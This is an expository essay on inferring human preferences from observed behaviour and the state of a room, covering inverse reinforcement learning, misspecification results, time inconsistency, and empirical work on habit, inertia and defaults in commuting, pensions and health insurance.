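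The argument about simplicity has weak points. The length of a program depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the sensible explanation could be a single character in a suitably contrived language. But whoever designed that language would already need to know the answer. One could also object that a small difference in length can mean a large difference in probability, because a simplicity prior normally halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs took ten bits, the reversed explanation would start out about a thousand times less likely than the sensible one. That would be reassuring if the sensible explanation were the shortest overall, but if it is hundreds of bits longer than a list of what Alice does, the same rule makes it far less likely than the list.

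### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that preferences can be inferred, but only with *normative assumptions* that observation alone can't provide. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People must already share some of them, since they often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes.

We can assume that nearly everyone would rather be fed than hungry and sleep in a bed than on the floor. If Alice's fridge is full and her bed is made, she seems to be getting things that nearly everyone wants, so she is unlikely to be systematically defeating her own purposes. This is good evidence that β is positive for her vases too, provided that she has one planner for everything.

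Algorithms can do the same, much as Reddy and colleagues learned people's beliefs about a game's controls from tasks with known goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that most methods assume a planner, and instead learns one from data, as Rohin Shah and others did in 2019. An early version of Shah's work, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a promising first try, started with a flexible planner close to Boltzmann rationality and adjusted it to fit someone who made systematic mistakes. That starting point is a normative assumption, because it favors nearly sensible planners over strange ones that fit equally well. Learning a planner from people whose rewards are known instead requires assuming that the next person will make the same kinds of mistakes.

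What people say about themselves is also evidence. A "no more biscuits" note on the fridge suggests that its author regrets eating them. But writing a note is also behaviour, and a planner that reverses everything could have produced it too. The observer has to make the reasonable assumption that people mostly mean what they write.

It may also help to know how somebody reached a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house and would lose only if he held the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain the call. If we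 could see that she calculated the odds from the cards and called because they were above a half, we would know that she wanted the money. However, we would have to work out which part of her reasoning represented the odds, which is easy in a program with labelled variables and very hard in a brain.

### Telling temptation from preference

Another approach is to allow only a short list of well-understood failings. Evans and colleagues consider people who may have false beliefs and may also be *time-inconsistent*, meaning they make plans and later abandon them. They model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to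 $3.23. A person who chooses the later $110 will want to switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10, but discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to it. She starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, and the route to the café passes the shop. At the start, the café is worth 10 / 6 = 1.7 to her and the doughnut 6 / 4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 3.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call a person like this *naive*, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A *sophisticated* person with the same tastes does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

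Their algorithm jointly infers how much a person likes each restaurant, her beliefs about which are open, how impatient she is, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent. In one test, the data showed a person eating doughnuts twice and going to the café once, by the roundabout route. The algorithm assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the trip to the café as a random error.

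Evans and colleagues then compared the algorithm with people. In one experiment, 120 participants saw either the direct walk that ended in the doughnut shop or the long detour to the café. They had already seen the person choose the café twice and knew the person was well informed. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the direct walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. In another experiment, participants without background information wrote their own explanations. The three most common involved preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer doughnut shop, and the algorithm ranked the same three highest.

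The comparison for the person who ate doughnuts twice is less convincing. Of 50 participants, 54% thought that she preferred the café, which the paper presents as agreement with the algorithm's 59%. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points, but a 95% margin for 50 answers to a two-option question would normally be about 14. With either margin, the result is consistent with an even split. It does show that many people don't simply count choices, since a count would have favored doughnuts.

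Evans and colleagues' algorithm avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it considers so few planners. It assumes that people act against their own interests only through impatience, ignorance or random error. This assumption makes it possible to infer what people want, but the algorithm could still get the wrong answer for someone with a different failing. Evans and colleagues also used human judgement as the standard of success, and they say that the field needs other standards.

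### What a single state leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer Alice's whole policy. An observer who sees only the state of a room has much less information. Any two explanations that produce the same policy also produce the same states with the same probabilities, and different policies can lead to the same state. An observer who finds Alice in the doughnut shop can't tell whether she went straight there or set out for the café, and her route was the evidence that she was tempted.

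A single state also gives little evidence about the product of β and the difference in value, which a long record determines well. A record of 70 teas and 30 coffees is about 500 trillion times as likely to come from a person who picks tea 70% of the time as from one who picks it 30% of the time. A single cup with a teabag in it is only about 2.3 times as likely.

Some failings do leave traces. An alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom suggests that its owner wants to get up and knows she would switch it off if she could reach it from bed. Like the person who takes a detour around the doughnut shop, she is planning around her own weakness. A naive person with the same wish would not foresee the problem and would keep her clock on the bedside table, where it looks like anyone else's.

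### People who are still finding out what they like

All of these models treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) considers people who are still learning. In its simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. If swaps happen half the time, it makes no difference which button a person presses. Someone who knows this picks at random, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. Someone who doesn't know it will tend to repeat a press that gave her the fruit she likes and switch buttons otherwise, so her pattern of switching is evidence of what she wants even though it doesn't affect what she gets.

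Giles and Chan then simulated people in a grid of 25 squares with 25 possible reward functions. With β = 2, observing a learner could be more informative than observing someone who had finished learning, but with β = 10 it was less informative. In small, randomly generated environments, learners revealed less with each attempt but more in total. Giles and Chan think this is because learners reacted to a wide variety of experiences, while people who had finished learning kept repeating the same nearly perfect behaviour.

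This only helped when the observer knew that the person was learning. When the observer treated a learner as someone with fixed habits of choice, the probability it gave to the true reward function was barely above its initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. It mattered less if the observer knew that the person was learning but assumed a somewhat different method of learning. The probability was then often 20% or more. These results come entirely from simulations, so we can't tell from them how well the models describe human learning.

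The state of a room sometimes reflects its owner trying things out. Suppose a cupboard has five boxes that each held 20 teabags, and four are now missing one bag each while the fifth is missing 19. An observer who assumes fixed tastes and a fixed β will infer that the owner picks something other than her favourite about 17% of the time. It seems more likely that she tried each tea once and then drank the same one 18 times in a row, in which case her preference is much clearer than the observer infers.

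### Which errors are tolerable

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters which errors lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call a model robust to an error if an observer who makes that error still infers an acceptable reward function from unlimited data. They consider two standards for what is acceptable. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to recommend the same best behaviour as the true one, and the stronger one requires it to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

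| Assumed model | Errors that still allow the right best behaviour | Errors that still allow the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any that leave the best action the most likely one and every action possible | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

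Someone who maximises *causal entropy* values randomness in her own behaviour as well as reward. RLSP uses this model, although Shah and colleagues call Alice Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate use that term for a person who chooses noisily now and expects to act perfectly afterwards. The softened maximum in RLSP's formula means that Alice allows for her own future noise, as in Skalse and Abate's causal entropy model. The Boltzmann and causal entropy models are the same for a single choice, such as the one in the corridor.

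The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Suppose someone takes her favourite jam 60% of the time, her second favourite 10% of the time, and her least favourite 30% of the time because it is at the front of the shelf. An observer using this model will identify her favourite correctly but put the other two in the wrong order. If she takes the jam at the front more often than her favourite, the observer will get the favourite wrong too. Temptation, inertia and false beliefs can all make the best action less common than another, which violates the model's assumption.

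No standard model of human rationality is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour identically. It proves that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, the distance can be at least 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a small error in either would do little harm.

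This can happen when a reward function contains something like a loan. Suppose that Alice's reward function gives her 90 for entering the cellar and takes away 100 when she leaves on the next step. If her discount factor is 0.9, the future loss counts as 90 and cancels the gain, so she doesn't care whether she goes in. She would behave the same way if the amounts were 90 million and 100 million. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 therefore can't distinguish either reward function from one that assigns no reward or penalty to the cellar. Now suppose that Alice really is indifferent to the cellar and that her discount factor is 0.91. If her reward function contained the larger loan, going in would give her a net loss of a million, and she would avoid the cellar. The observer can't use her behavior to rule out that reward function, because the assumed discount factor is off by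 0.01.

Small errors about behaviour can cause similar mistakes about preferences. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality. The mistake may be trivial if the person hardly cares which drink she gets, but not if she cares a great deal and chooses almost at random, which would produce the same behaviour.

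These theorems describe the worst case among all possible reward functions, many of which are very odd. RLSP is partly protected because its short list of features usually can't express rewards for entering and leaving a cellar, and its prior makes enormous weights improbable. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions may avoid some of the bad cases, but the true reward has to be among those that remain. They also prove that if a model can't tolerate an error when the observer sees the policy, it can't tolerate that error when she sees only something calculated from the policy, as long as the true behaviour is possible under her model. The probabilities of finding a room in various states are calculated from the policy, so seeing only the state doesn't make any of these errors tolerable.

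### The position in 2026

Recent work has mostly made the limits more precise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that an algorithm with the wrong behavioural model still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. Obtaining a well-defined reward is therefore not evidence that the behavioural model was right.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study an AI system that sees which option a user picks each time but not how well it turns out. Suppose a café is good on 60% of visits, and the user remembers 90% of the good visits and half of the bad ones as good. She will remember 74% of her visits as good (0.9 × 60% + 0.5 × 40%), so she will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the café were good on 74% of visits. Biechy and colleagues prove that the system cannot tell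 these two users apart from their choices, however many it observes. However, a user who distorts all her experiences in the same way will still rank the cafés correctly if she remembers good visits as good more often than bad ones.

Confirmation bias, in which people discount bad experiences of things they already believe are good, is more harmful. Biechy and colleagues prove that it can keep someone on a worse option forever. A system that can interfere may be able to detect the bias by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row and seeing whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would. It is still unknown whether a system could detect the bias just by watching. A system that sees only the state in which people left a room can't arrange any failures, so it has to rely on assumptions about the people who lived there.

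She can at least repeat the calculation with different assumptions. For the vase in the corridor, starting from even odds, the results are:

| Assumed planner | Likelihood ratio | Probability that people care |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 2.1 | 67% |
| β = 1 | 2.8 | 74% |
| β = 2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| β = 1, but people who care are too distracted to notice the vase half the time | 1.9 | 66% |
| β = 1 or −1, equally likely | 1 | 50% |

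This example assumes that a distracted person walks like an indifferent one. The conclusion that people probably care about the vase holds unless there is an even chance that they do the opposite of what they want. The exact probability is much less robust. A robot that needed to be 80% sure before going out of its way to protect the vase would act differently depending on the value of β its designers chose.

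## Separating habit from preference

Whatever value the designers choose for β, the Boltzmann formula assumes that people choose afresh at every step. A family whose sofa has faced a blank wall for five years has probably hardly thought about it. But the formula treats those years as more than 1,800 daily decisions to leave the sofa there, which would imply that the family likes looking at the wall.

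The sofa is a case of inertia. A *habit* is an action that people repeat in a familiar situation without weighing the alternatives again, such as dropping their keys on the same shelf every evening. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, cite an estimate that people repeat about 45% of their behaviour daily. Both inertia and habit can make one old decision look like many new ones, but they can leave different traces. Dust gathers under a sofa that nobody moves, while keys scratch the shelf they land on.

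Suppose the family sold their television five years ago, and each year there is a 10% chance that they reconsider where the sofa should go. The probability that they have never done so is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even if every such family would move the sofa as soon as they thought about it, most would still have it facing the wall. If a family that likes the arrangement always keeps it, finding the sofa still facing the wall gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.59 = 1.7 in favour of their liking it, which raises a probability of 50% to only 63%.

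After 20 years, only 12% of the families who would rather move the sofa would still have it facing the wall, and the ratio would be 8.2. But this assumes that all families reconsider equally often. If half of them reconsider with probability 0.19 a year and the other half with probability 0.01, the average is still 0.1, but 42% would have the sofa facing the wall after 20 years and the ratio would be only 2.4. The ratio is lower because most of the families who have not reconsidered by then are the ones who rarely do.

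### Liking something or being used to it

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, starts from researchers' observation that people who have had an accident, a job or a period of unemployment are more likely to have another. This could happen because people differ in lasting ways. The earlier event could also make the later one more likely, which economists call *true state dependence*. If lasting differences produce the whole pattern, Heckman (1978), in *Simple Statistical Models for Discrete Panel Data*, calls the state dependence "spurious".

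Habit and preference can be hard to tell apart, as two invented offices show. In the first, half the staff prefer tea and half prefer coffee, and each person picks their favourite on 90% of mornings. In the second, nobody has a favourite, but each person has an 82% chance of repeating the previous morning's drink.

| What an observer could count | Office with lasting tastes | Office with habits |
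|---|---|---|
| People drinking tea on one morning | 50% | 50% |
| People having the same drink two mornings running | 82% | 82% |
| People having tea on the third morning, after coffee and then tea | 50% | 82% |
| People having the same drink 20 working days later | 82% | 50% |

A single snapshot can't distinguish the first office, where people choose drinks by taste, from the second, where they choose by habit. Records of two consecutive mornings can't either, but a third morning can help. In the first office, someone who has had coffee and then tea is equally likely to be a tea lover or a coffee lover, so her next drink is equally likely to be either. In the second office, her next drink depends only on yesterday's, so she will probably have tea again. After 20 days, her first drink still helps predict what she will have in the first office, but is of little use in the second.

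The offices are unusually easy to separate because each has only one source of repetition. If people also drink tea for a week whenever they have a cold, they will repeat their choice without having either a lasting taste for tea or a habit. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* describes a dispute of this kind about women's employment. Economists had thought that lasting differences between women were very important in explaining why some stayed in work and others stayed out. In 1999, Hyslop allowed for unobserved influences that carry over from one period to the next and found that lasting differences were much less important. So even a record of the same people over several years may not separate habit from preference without assumptions about what else persists.

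A more direct test is to interrupt the repetition. If the tea runs out for a week in both offices, most of the tea lovers in the first will return to it when a new box arrives. In the second, most people will keep drinking coffee for a while.

### Closing the usual route

In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of that time. Larcom and colleagues used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning outside the strike and travelled on at least one strike day. Before the strike, these commuters made their usual journey about 84% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether people who had to try another route went back to the old one when the stations reopened.

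Most commuters went back to their usual journey after the strike, but some didn't. The probability of making that journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more among commuters who had departed from it during the strike than among the others. Of the 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, those who travelled differently during it were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have switched a week after it ended.

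These estimates may be too high, because they compare people according to what they did during the strike. Someone who started a new job that week would have travelled differently during and after the strike, and would be wrongly counted as having learned a better route from it. Comparing people by whether their usual station closed avoids this problem, and gives estimates of only 0.9 points for all commuters and 2.6 for the very regular ones. Larcom and colleagues prefer the higher estimates, because they think counting people who normally changed trains at a closed station as unaffected makes the lower ones too low. By either set of estimates, the strike permanently changed the journeys of only a small minority.

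It is also not clear that habit had kept this minority on their old routes, since they may not have known a better one. Distances on the Underground map have a correlation of only 0.22 with the real ones, and commuters from areas where the map was more misleading were more likely to change routes. If they didn't know the better route, their old one could still have been their favourite among those they knew.

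Finding a better route also takes trouble. Larcom and colleagues use a standard rule for deciding when to stop searching, under which it is worth trying another route as long as the cost c of trying it is less than

∫ (x − z) dF(x), over all x greater than z

Here z is the value of the present route, x is the unknown value of the new one and F is the probability distribution of x. Only improvements count, because a commuter who dislikes the new route can go back. The affected commuters saved an average of about 20 seconds each way after the strike. If that lasts for four years, the expected gain is worth roughly £380, so trying a new route for one morning is worthwhile unless it costs more than that.

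That seems far too much, but the calculation is rough. The comparison based on closed stations gives a saving of about 10 seconds each way, which would halve the figure. Commuters may also have kept to their routes because they underestimated their chance of finding a better one, not out of habit. Larcom and colleagues say in their working paper that search costs are unlikely to explain what people did, but in the version published in 2017 they say only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain it.

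The researchers also argue that commuters had not simply formed a new habit during the strike, because habits take much longer than two days to form and many people went on experimenting afterwards. One commuter from Sydenham to Canary Wharf seems much more likely to have compared routes than to have formed a habit. This commuter tried a route on the Docklands Light Railway during the strike, alternated between it and the old route for a while, and then settled on the new one.

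### Changing what happens by default

A *default* is what someone gets by doing nothing. If people chose only by how much they liked the options, it should make little difference which one was the default. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, tested this on 401(k)s, the retirement savings plans that American employers offer. They compared people hired before and after automatic enrolment began, which signs up new employees unless they refuse.

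Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment. A substantial fraction of the people who joined this way kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Their accounts are therefore poor evidence that they wanted to save at this rate or in this fund.

Not saving is also poor evidence of preference, at least early on. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the US, follows employees hired before automatic enrolment. About 25% were saving after one month, 55% after two and 80% after 20 months. An observer looking at their accounts after one month might have concluded that three quarters of them didn't want to save.

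*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) reports that half of the participants under automatic enrolment still had the default contribution rate and the default fund after three years. If no participant wanted these defaults, and everyone was equally likely to reconsider in any year, the yearly chance of reconsidering was about 21%, since 0.79³ is about 0.5. If some did want them, the others must have reconsidered more often for half to remain.

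Madrian and Shea think that employees stayed with the default partly because they took it as advice about how to invest, not only out of inertia. Someone who trusts her employer to have picked a sensible rate may have thought about her pension and decided to follow the suggestion. Her account is then good evidence that she wants what a knowledgeable person would recommend, but not that she would have picked this rate herself. The same could be true of a tenant who leaves the boiler as the plumber set it. A company could test this by writing to some new employees that it had picked the default for its own administrative convenience. People who would otherwise have taken the default as advice should then switch away from it more often, while the letter would make no difference to those who never read it.

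Later research has greatly reduced the estimated effect of defaults on saving. InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find* reports that economists used to estimate that automatic enrolment raised saving by 2.2% of income. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, put the long-run figure at 0.6%, based on nine plans. Automatic escalation, which raises people's contributions over time unless they object, adds another 0.3%. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that at companies that introduced both features together, the gap in saving between people hired before and after the change was 3.5% of income at first, but 0.8% once the researchers accounted for what employees later did.

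Employees often changed jobs before the employer's contributions fully belonged to them, and withdrew a large percentage of their savings when they left. This is compatible with people keeping firmly to the default for as long as they stay in a job. Changing jobs interrupts the arrangement, as the strike interrupted people's journeys, although someone who withdraws money between jobs may need it.

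The finding on escalation is better evidence that inertia has limits. Only 40% of the employees given escalation as the default had their contributions raised on the first date, and more opted out later. People evidently accept some defaults more readily than others, so an observer can't assume that they reconsider one decision as often as another.

### Comparing newcomers with people who chose earlier

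Newcomers have to choose under present conditions, while people who chose earlier can keep what they have. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, measured how much this matters using a large company's change to its health insurance. He describes the comparison in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). Employees who joined one year could choose a comprehensive plan at the old premium. The premium rose the next year, but those already on the plan kept it by default. After the rise, the plan was much less common among that year's new employees than among those who had joined the year before. Each group had about 1,500 people, and the two were almost identical demographically.

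An observer can use such a comparison to estimate how many people reconsidered. Let p be the share of earlier employees who had a plan before the price changed, e the share of them who have it now, and n the share of newcomers who choose it. If people who reconsider choose as newcomers do, the share who reconsidered is

λ = (p − e) / (p − n)

Suppose 60% of last year's recruits took the comprehensive plan and 50% still have it, but only 20% of this year's recruits choose it. Then λ, the share of last year's recruits who reconsidered, is 10 / 40, or a quarter. The other three quarters still have whatever they picked last year. An observer who assumed that 50% of recruits want the plan at its new price would greatly overestimate its popularity.

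Because the groups are similar, different tastes probably don't explain the gap, but a year with a plan can change what someone wants from it. An employee who has learned how to make claims may now have good reasons to prefer her old plan, and would choose differently from a newcomer even after careful thought. Others may stay because they find the forms tiresome or never notice that the price has gone up. Handel estimates that employees gave up an average of $2,032 a year through inertia, though the figure depends on his model of their health risks and attitudes to risk. Few people would pay that much to avoid filling in a form, so paperwork is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Inattention could still be the cause, because someone who doesn't look at the new prices doesn't know what she is giving up.

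### When a habit deserves trust

An old choice that nobody has reconsidered can still be a good one. Suppose Alice chooses between two arrangements for her kitchen, picks the one she prefers with probability 0.88, and never thinks about it again. Suppose also that her preference reverses with probability 0.05 each year. After five years, there is about an 80% chance that she prefers the same arrangement as at the start, and a 72% chance that she has the one she now prefers. Her habit would be fairly good evidence of what she wants, even though it doesn't reflect a recent decision.

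The families with the sofa were different because their circumstances had all changed when the television went, as had those of the employees whose premiums rose. An observer deciding how much to trust a habit should therefore look for changes since it began. A desk by the window probably still suits its owner if the view is the same, but its position is weaker evidence of what the owner wants if somebody has since built a car park outside.

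The strike gives some support to this defence of habit. Larcom and colleagues assume in their calculations that about 5% of the affected commuters discovered a better route. If so, the other 95% did not, and their old routes may have been as good as anything they could find. But the network was crowded and the morning was wet, so it was a poor time to test alternatives, and the researchers expect that more people would have switched after experimenting in calmer conditions. They also point out that settling for a good enough route can be rational when looking for a better one takes effort, although they doubt that this explains their own results.

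People may also want things to stay the same for its own sake. A blind resident needs her chairs to be where she expects them, and might prefer an awkward arrangement that never changes to a series of better ones. A family may keep its cutlery in the drawer furthest from the table. They would not put it there in a new kitchen, but if a robot moved it overnight, they would open the wrong drawer for weeks. The robot therefore can't infer that they want the cutlery moved now from evidence that they would choose a different drawer if they started again.

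Correcting real mistakes can have bad results when many people are involved. Handel calculates that helping employees choose better plans would have substantially increased *adverse selection*, in which people who expect high medical costs are left together in the generous plan and its premium rises.

### Adding inertia to RLSP

RLSP could represent inertia by giving Alice a probability λ of reconsidering at each step. If she doesn't reconsider, she leaves things alone:

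P(a | s, θ) = λ · π(a | s, θ) + (1 − λ) · k(a)

Here π is the Boltzmann formula that RLSP already uses, and k(a) is 1 if a is the action of leaving things alone and 0 otherwise.

This makes changes much better evidence than omissions. If Alice changed something, she must have reconsidered, so that step contributes to the gradient as before. If she left everything alone, RLSP has to multiply the step's contribution by the probability that she reconsidered at all, which is

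λp / (1 − λ + λp)

where p is the probability that she would leave things alone after reconsidering. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this comes to 0.05 / 0.95, so a step in which she did nothing counts for only about a nineteenth of what it did before. (I.e., the model treats most such steps as ones in which she made no decision. It also assumes that she doesn't allow for her own inertia when she plans.) On her computer, a folder that she has renamed is then good evidence of how she likes to label things, but one still called "New folder" is hardly any.

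The model could also subtract a *switching cost*, κ, from the value of any action that changes an earlier choice. RLSP's rewards depend only on states, so each state would have to record whether Alice has just changed something. Modelling a habit requires a longer record, which includes what she did last time, so that the model can make repeating it more attractive. If she could leave her keys in any of ten places, recording the last one would multiply the number of states by up to ten.

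The two models can give the same prediction for a small improvement and very different predictions for a large one. Suppose Alice could gain 1 unit by moving the sofa, and treat each year as a single choice with β = 1. With a 0.1 chance of reconsidering, she moves it with probability 7% a year, and a switching cost of 3.54 gives the same probability. If she could gain 6 units instead, she would move it with probability 92% under the switching cost, but only 10% under the chance of reconsidering, because most years she never thinks about it. To tell which model fits, an observer would have to see how people respond when they have more to gain.

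The observer can't work out λ, the yearly probability that the family reconsiders where the sofa goes, from the sofa's position alone. A family that reconsiders with probability 0.1 a year for five years is almost as likely to have left it where it was as one that reconsiders with probability 0.05 a year for ten. Comparing newcomers' choices with those of people who chose earlier can provide an estimate, but the decision has to be a similar one, since people probably reconsider their breakfast more often than their pensions. The observer would also need to know when the family last chose and whether anything relevant had changed since.

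Sometimes the room contains evidence that somebody reconsidered. If there are four fresh dents in the carpet by the window, spaced like the sofa's feet, the family has probably tried the sofa there recently and moved it back. Its position opposite the blank wall is then much better evidence of what they want, because they have compared it with at least one alternative.

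## Testing the reading and acting on it

Evidence as helpful as the dents in the carpet is rare. An observer usually has to decide how far to trust a conclusion that rests on her guesses about how long people have been acting, what they started with and how reliably they do what they want. She can check the conclusion by changing these guesses, separately and together, and seeing whether the likelihood ratio stays on the same side of 1.

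### Changing the assumptions

The table below does this for the basket with two apples and the vase in the corridor. T is 5 or 20 steps for the apples, and 5 or 20 days for the vase. In the rows with an uncertain start, there is a 50% chance each that the basket already held two apples and that the vase was already broken. In the "distracted" columns, people who want apples or care about the vase forget about them at random half the time, and then behave like indifferent people.

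| T | Starting state | Apples | Apples, distracted | Vase | Vase, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Basket empty, vase whole | 14.6 | 13.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | Uncertain | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | Basket empty, vase whole | 0.001 | 0.23 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 20 | Uncertain | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 7.9 | 2.9 |

The first row suggests that Alice is a keen picker, but every other row favors indifference. The evidence for keenness depends on both a short T and an initially empty basket, so the observer should try to confirm both before she sends a robot up a ladder. Distraction never reverses the conclusion, but it can greatly change its strength. With 20 steps and an empty basket, it raises the ratio from 0.001 to 0.23, because a keen picker who keeps forgetting is much more likely to end up with only two apples.

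The vase's ratio is above 1 in every cell. The uncertain start doesn't change the ratio, because a broken vase stays broken. If the vase is whole now, it must have been whole at the start, so the chance that it began broken halves both probabilities.

This suggests that the observer can act cautiously on a conclusion if its direction stays the same under every combination of assumptions she can't rule out. Otherwise, she should treat it as a question to investigate. Conclusions about what people avoid will usually pass this test more often than conclusions about what they are trying to get done. Shah and colleagues are wary of inferred tasks for a separate reason, which is that a robot might carry one out instead of the task Alice set.

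Sometimes the observer can't rule out any of the rows. She could then average the probabilities, but the result may depend mostly on how she weights the rows. If Alice is undistracted and the observer gives equal weight to both values of T and to both starting states, the ratio is 0.26, or a 20% chance that Alice is keen. If the observer instead gives 80% to the shorter T and, independently, 80% to the empty basket, the ratio is 1.1 and the chance is 53%.

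The test can show that her reading depends on an assumption only if she thinks to change that assumption. Suppose a caretaker replaces any broken vase every Monday. An unbroken vase on Tuesday is then evidence about only one day, with a ratio of 1.1, however long people have been using the corridor. She could not learn this from the table. The table also doesn't account for people who do the opposite of what they want.

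A conclusion can also survive testing even though the evidence for it is weak. The vase's lowest ratio, 1.3, raises a probability of 50% to only 57%. That is enough to justify the robot taking two extra steps to avoid the vase, but not closing the corridor to protect it.

### When the room and the instruction disagree

People usually give a robot some instructions as well. In the gridworld experiments, RLSP's robots acted on a weighted sum of the two sources:

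final weights = inferred weights + λ · instructed weights

The number λ sets how much the instruction counts. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they compared, presumably by checking how much true reward the robot earned. Nobody could do this in a real house, because the true reward is what the robot is trying to find out. But one practical advantage of the sum is that the instruction can refer to features the inferred reward leaves out.

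Shah and colleagues expect the inferred reward and the instruction to conflict, because the inferred reward mostly favors keeping the room as it is, while following the instruction means changing it. Sometimes no value of λ resolves the conflict. Suppose the family with the sofa tells a robot to move it to the window. The inferred reward subtracts 3 for moving the sofa, which has been in the same place for years, and 2 for breaking a vase. The instruction is worth 1 if the sofa reaches the window and another 1 if the robot is quick, but taking the quick route would break the vase.

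| What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves the sofa alone | 0 |
| Moves it carefully | λ − 3 |
| Moves it quickly and breaks the vase | 2λ − 5 |

Moving the sofa carefully beats leaving it alone only if λ is above 3, but moving it quickly beats moving it carefully whenever λ is above 2. So whatever λ is, the robot will either ignore the family and leave the sofa alone, or move it quickly and break their vase.

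Shah and colleagues propose separating a person's task from a frame of background rules, which would solve this. If the robot kept the rule about vases but dropped the weight on the sofa's position, moving the sofa carefully would score λ and moving it quickly would score 2λ − 2. Any λ between 0 and 2 would produce the right behaviour. But it is hard to see how an algorithm could separate the two by observing one room. The family has kept the sofa in place and the vase whole for the same five years, and nothing in the room shows that the vase reflects a rule while the sofa's position is just an old arrangement.

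Another approach is to treat the instruction as evidence instead of adding it to the reward. Jeon and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, and an instruction is such a choice, since the family could have said something else. The sofa's five years facing a blank wall gave a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 in favor of the family liking it there. Suppose they are 20 times as likely to ask for it by the window if they want it there as if they don't. Starting from even odds, the odds that they want it moved are then 20 / 1.7, or about 12 to 1. The instruction outweighs the room's weak evidence about the sofa and does not change the conclusion about the vase.

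This works when the observer can say how reliable each source is. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) considers what to do when two methods are both confident and disagree. In its example, one method infers from Alice's words that she would prefer toast, and another infers from her choices that she wants cake. Perhaps she is trying to eat more healthily and chooses cake in moments of weakness, which the second method fails to model. If a robot added the two rewards together, it would lose the information that they disagree. The paper instead looks for a probability distribution over what Alice really wants, including values between the two answers, and assumes that the robot can gather more information before it commits.

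A related method, *inverse reward design*, treats a written reward function as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations she had in mind. Shah has suggested using its conclusions as the prior when running RLSP. He found this hard to test because the environments built for inverse reward design had no residents who had arranged things to suit themselves.

### Why the inferred reward should not be the final goal

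Shah warns against giving a machine the inferred reward as its final objective. He argues that without a good model of people's mistakes, an observer can't do better than the people she learned from, so she will mostly want to leave things as they are. His more modest aim is to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about what people want without asking more of them. He doesn't claim that the method would prevent a catastrophe.

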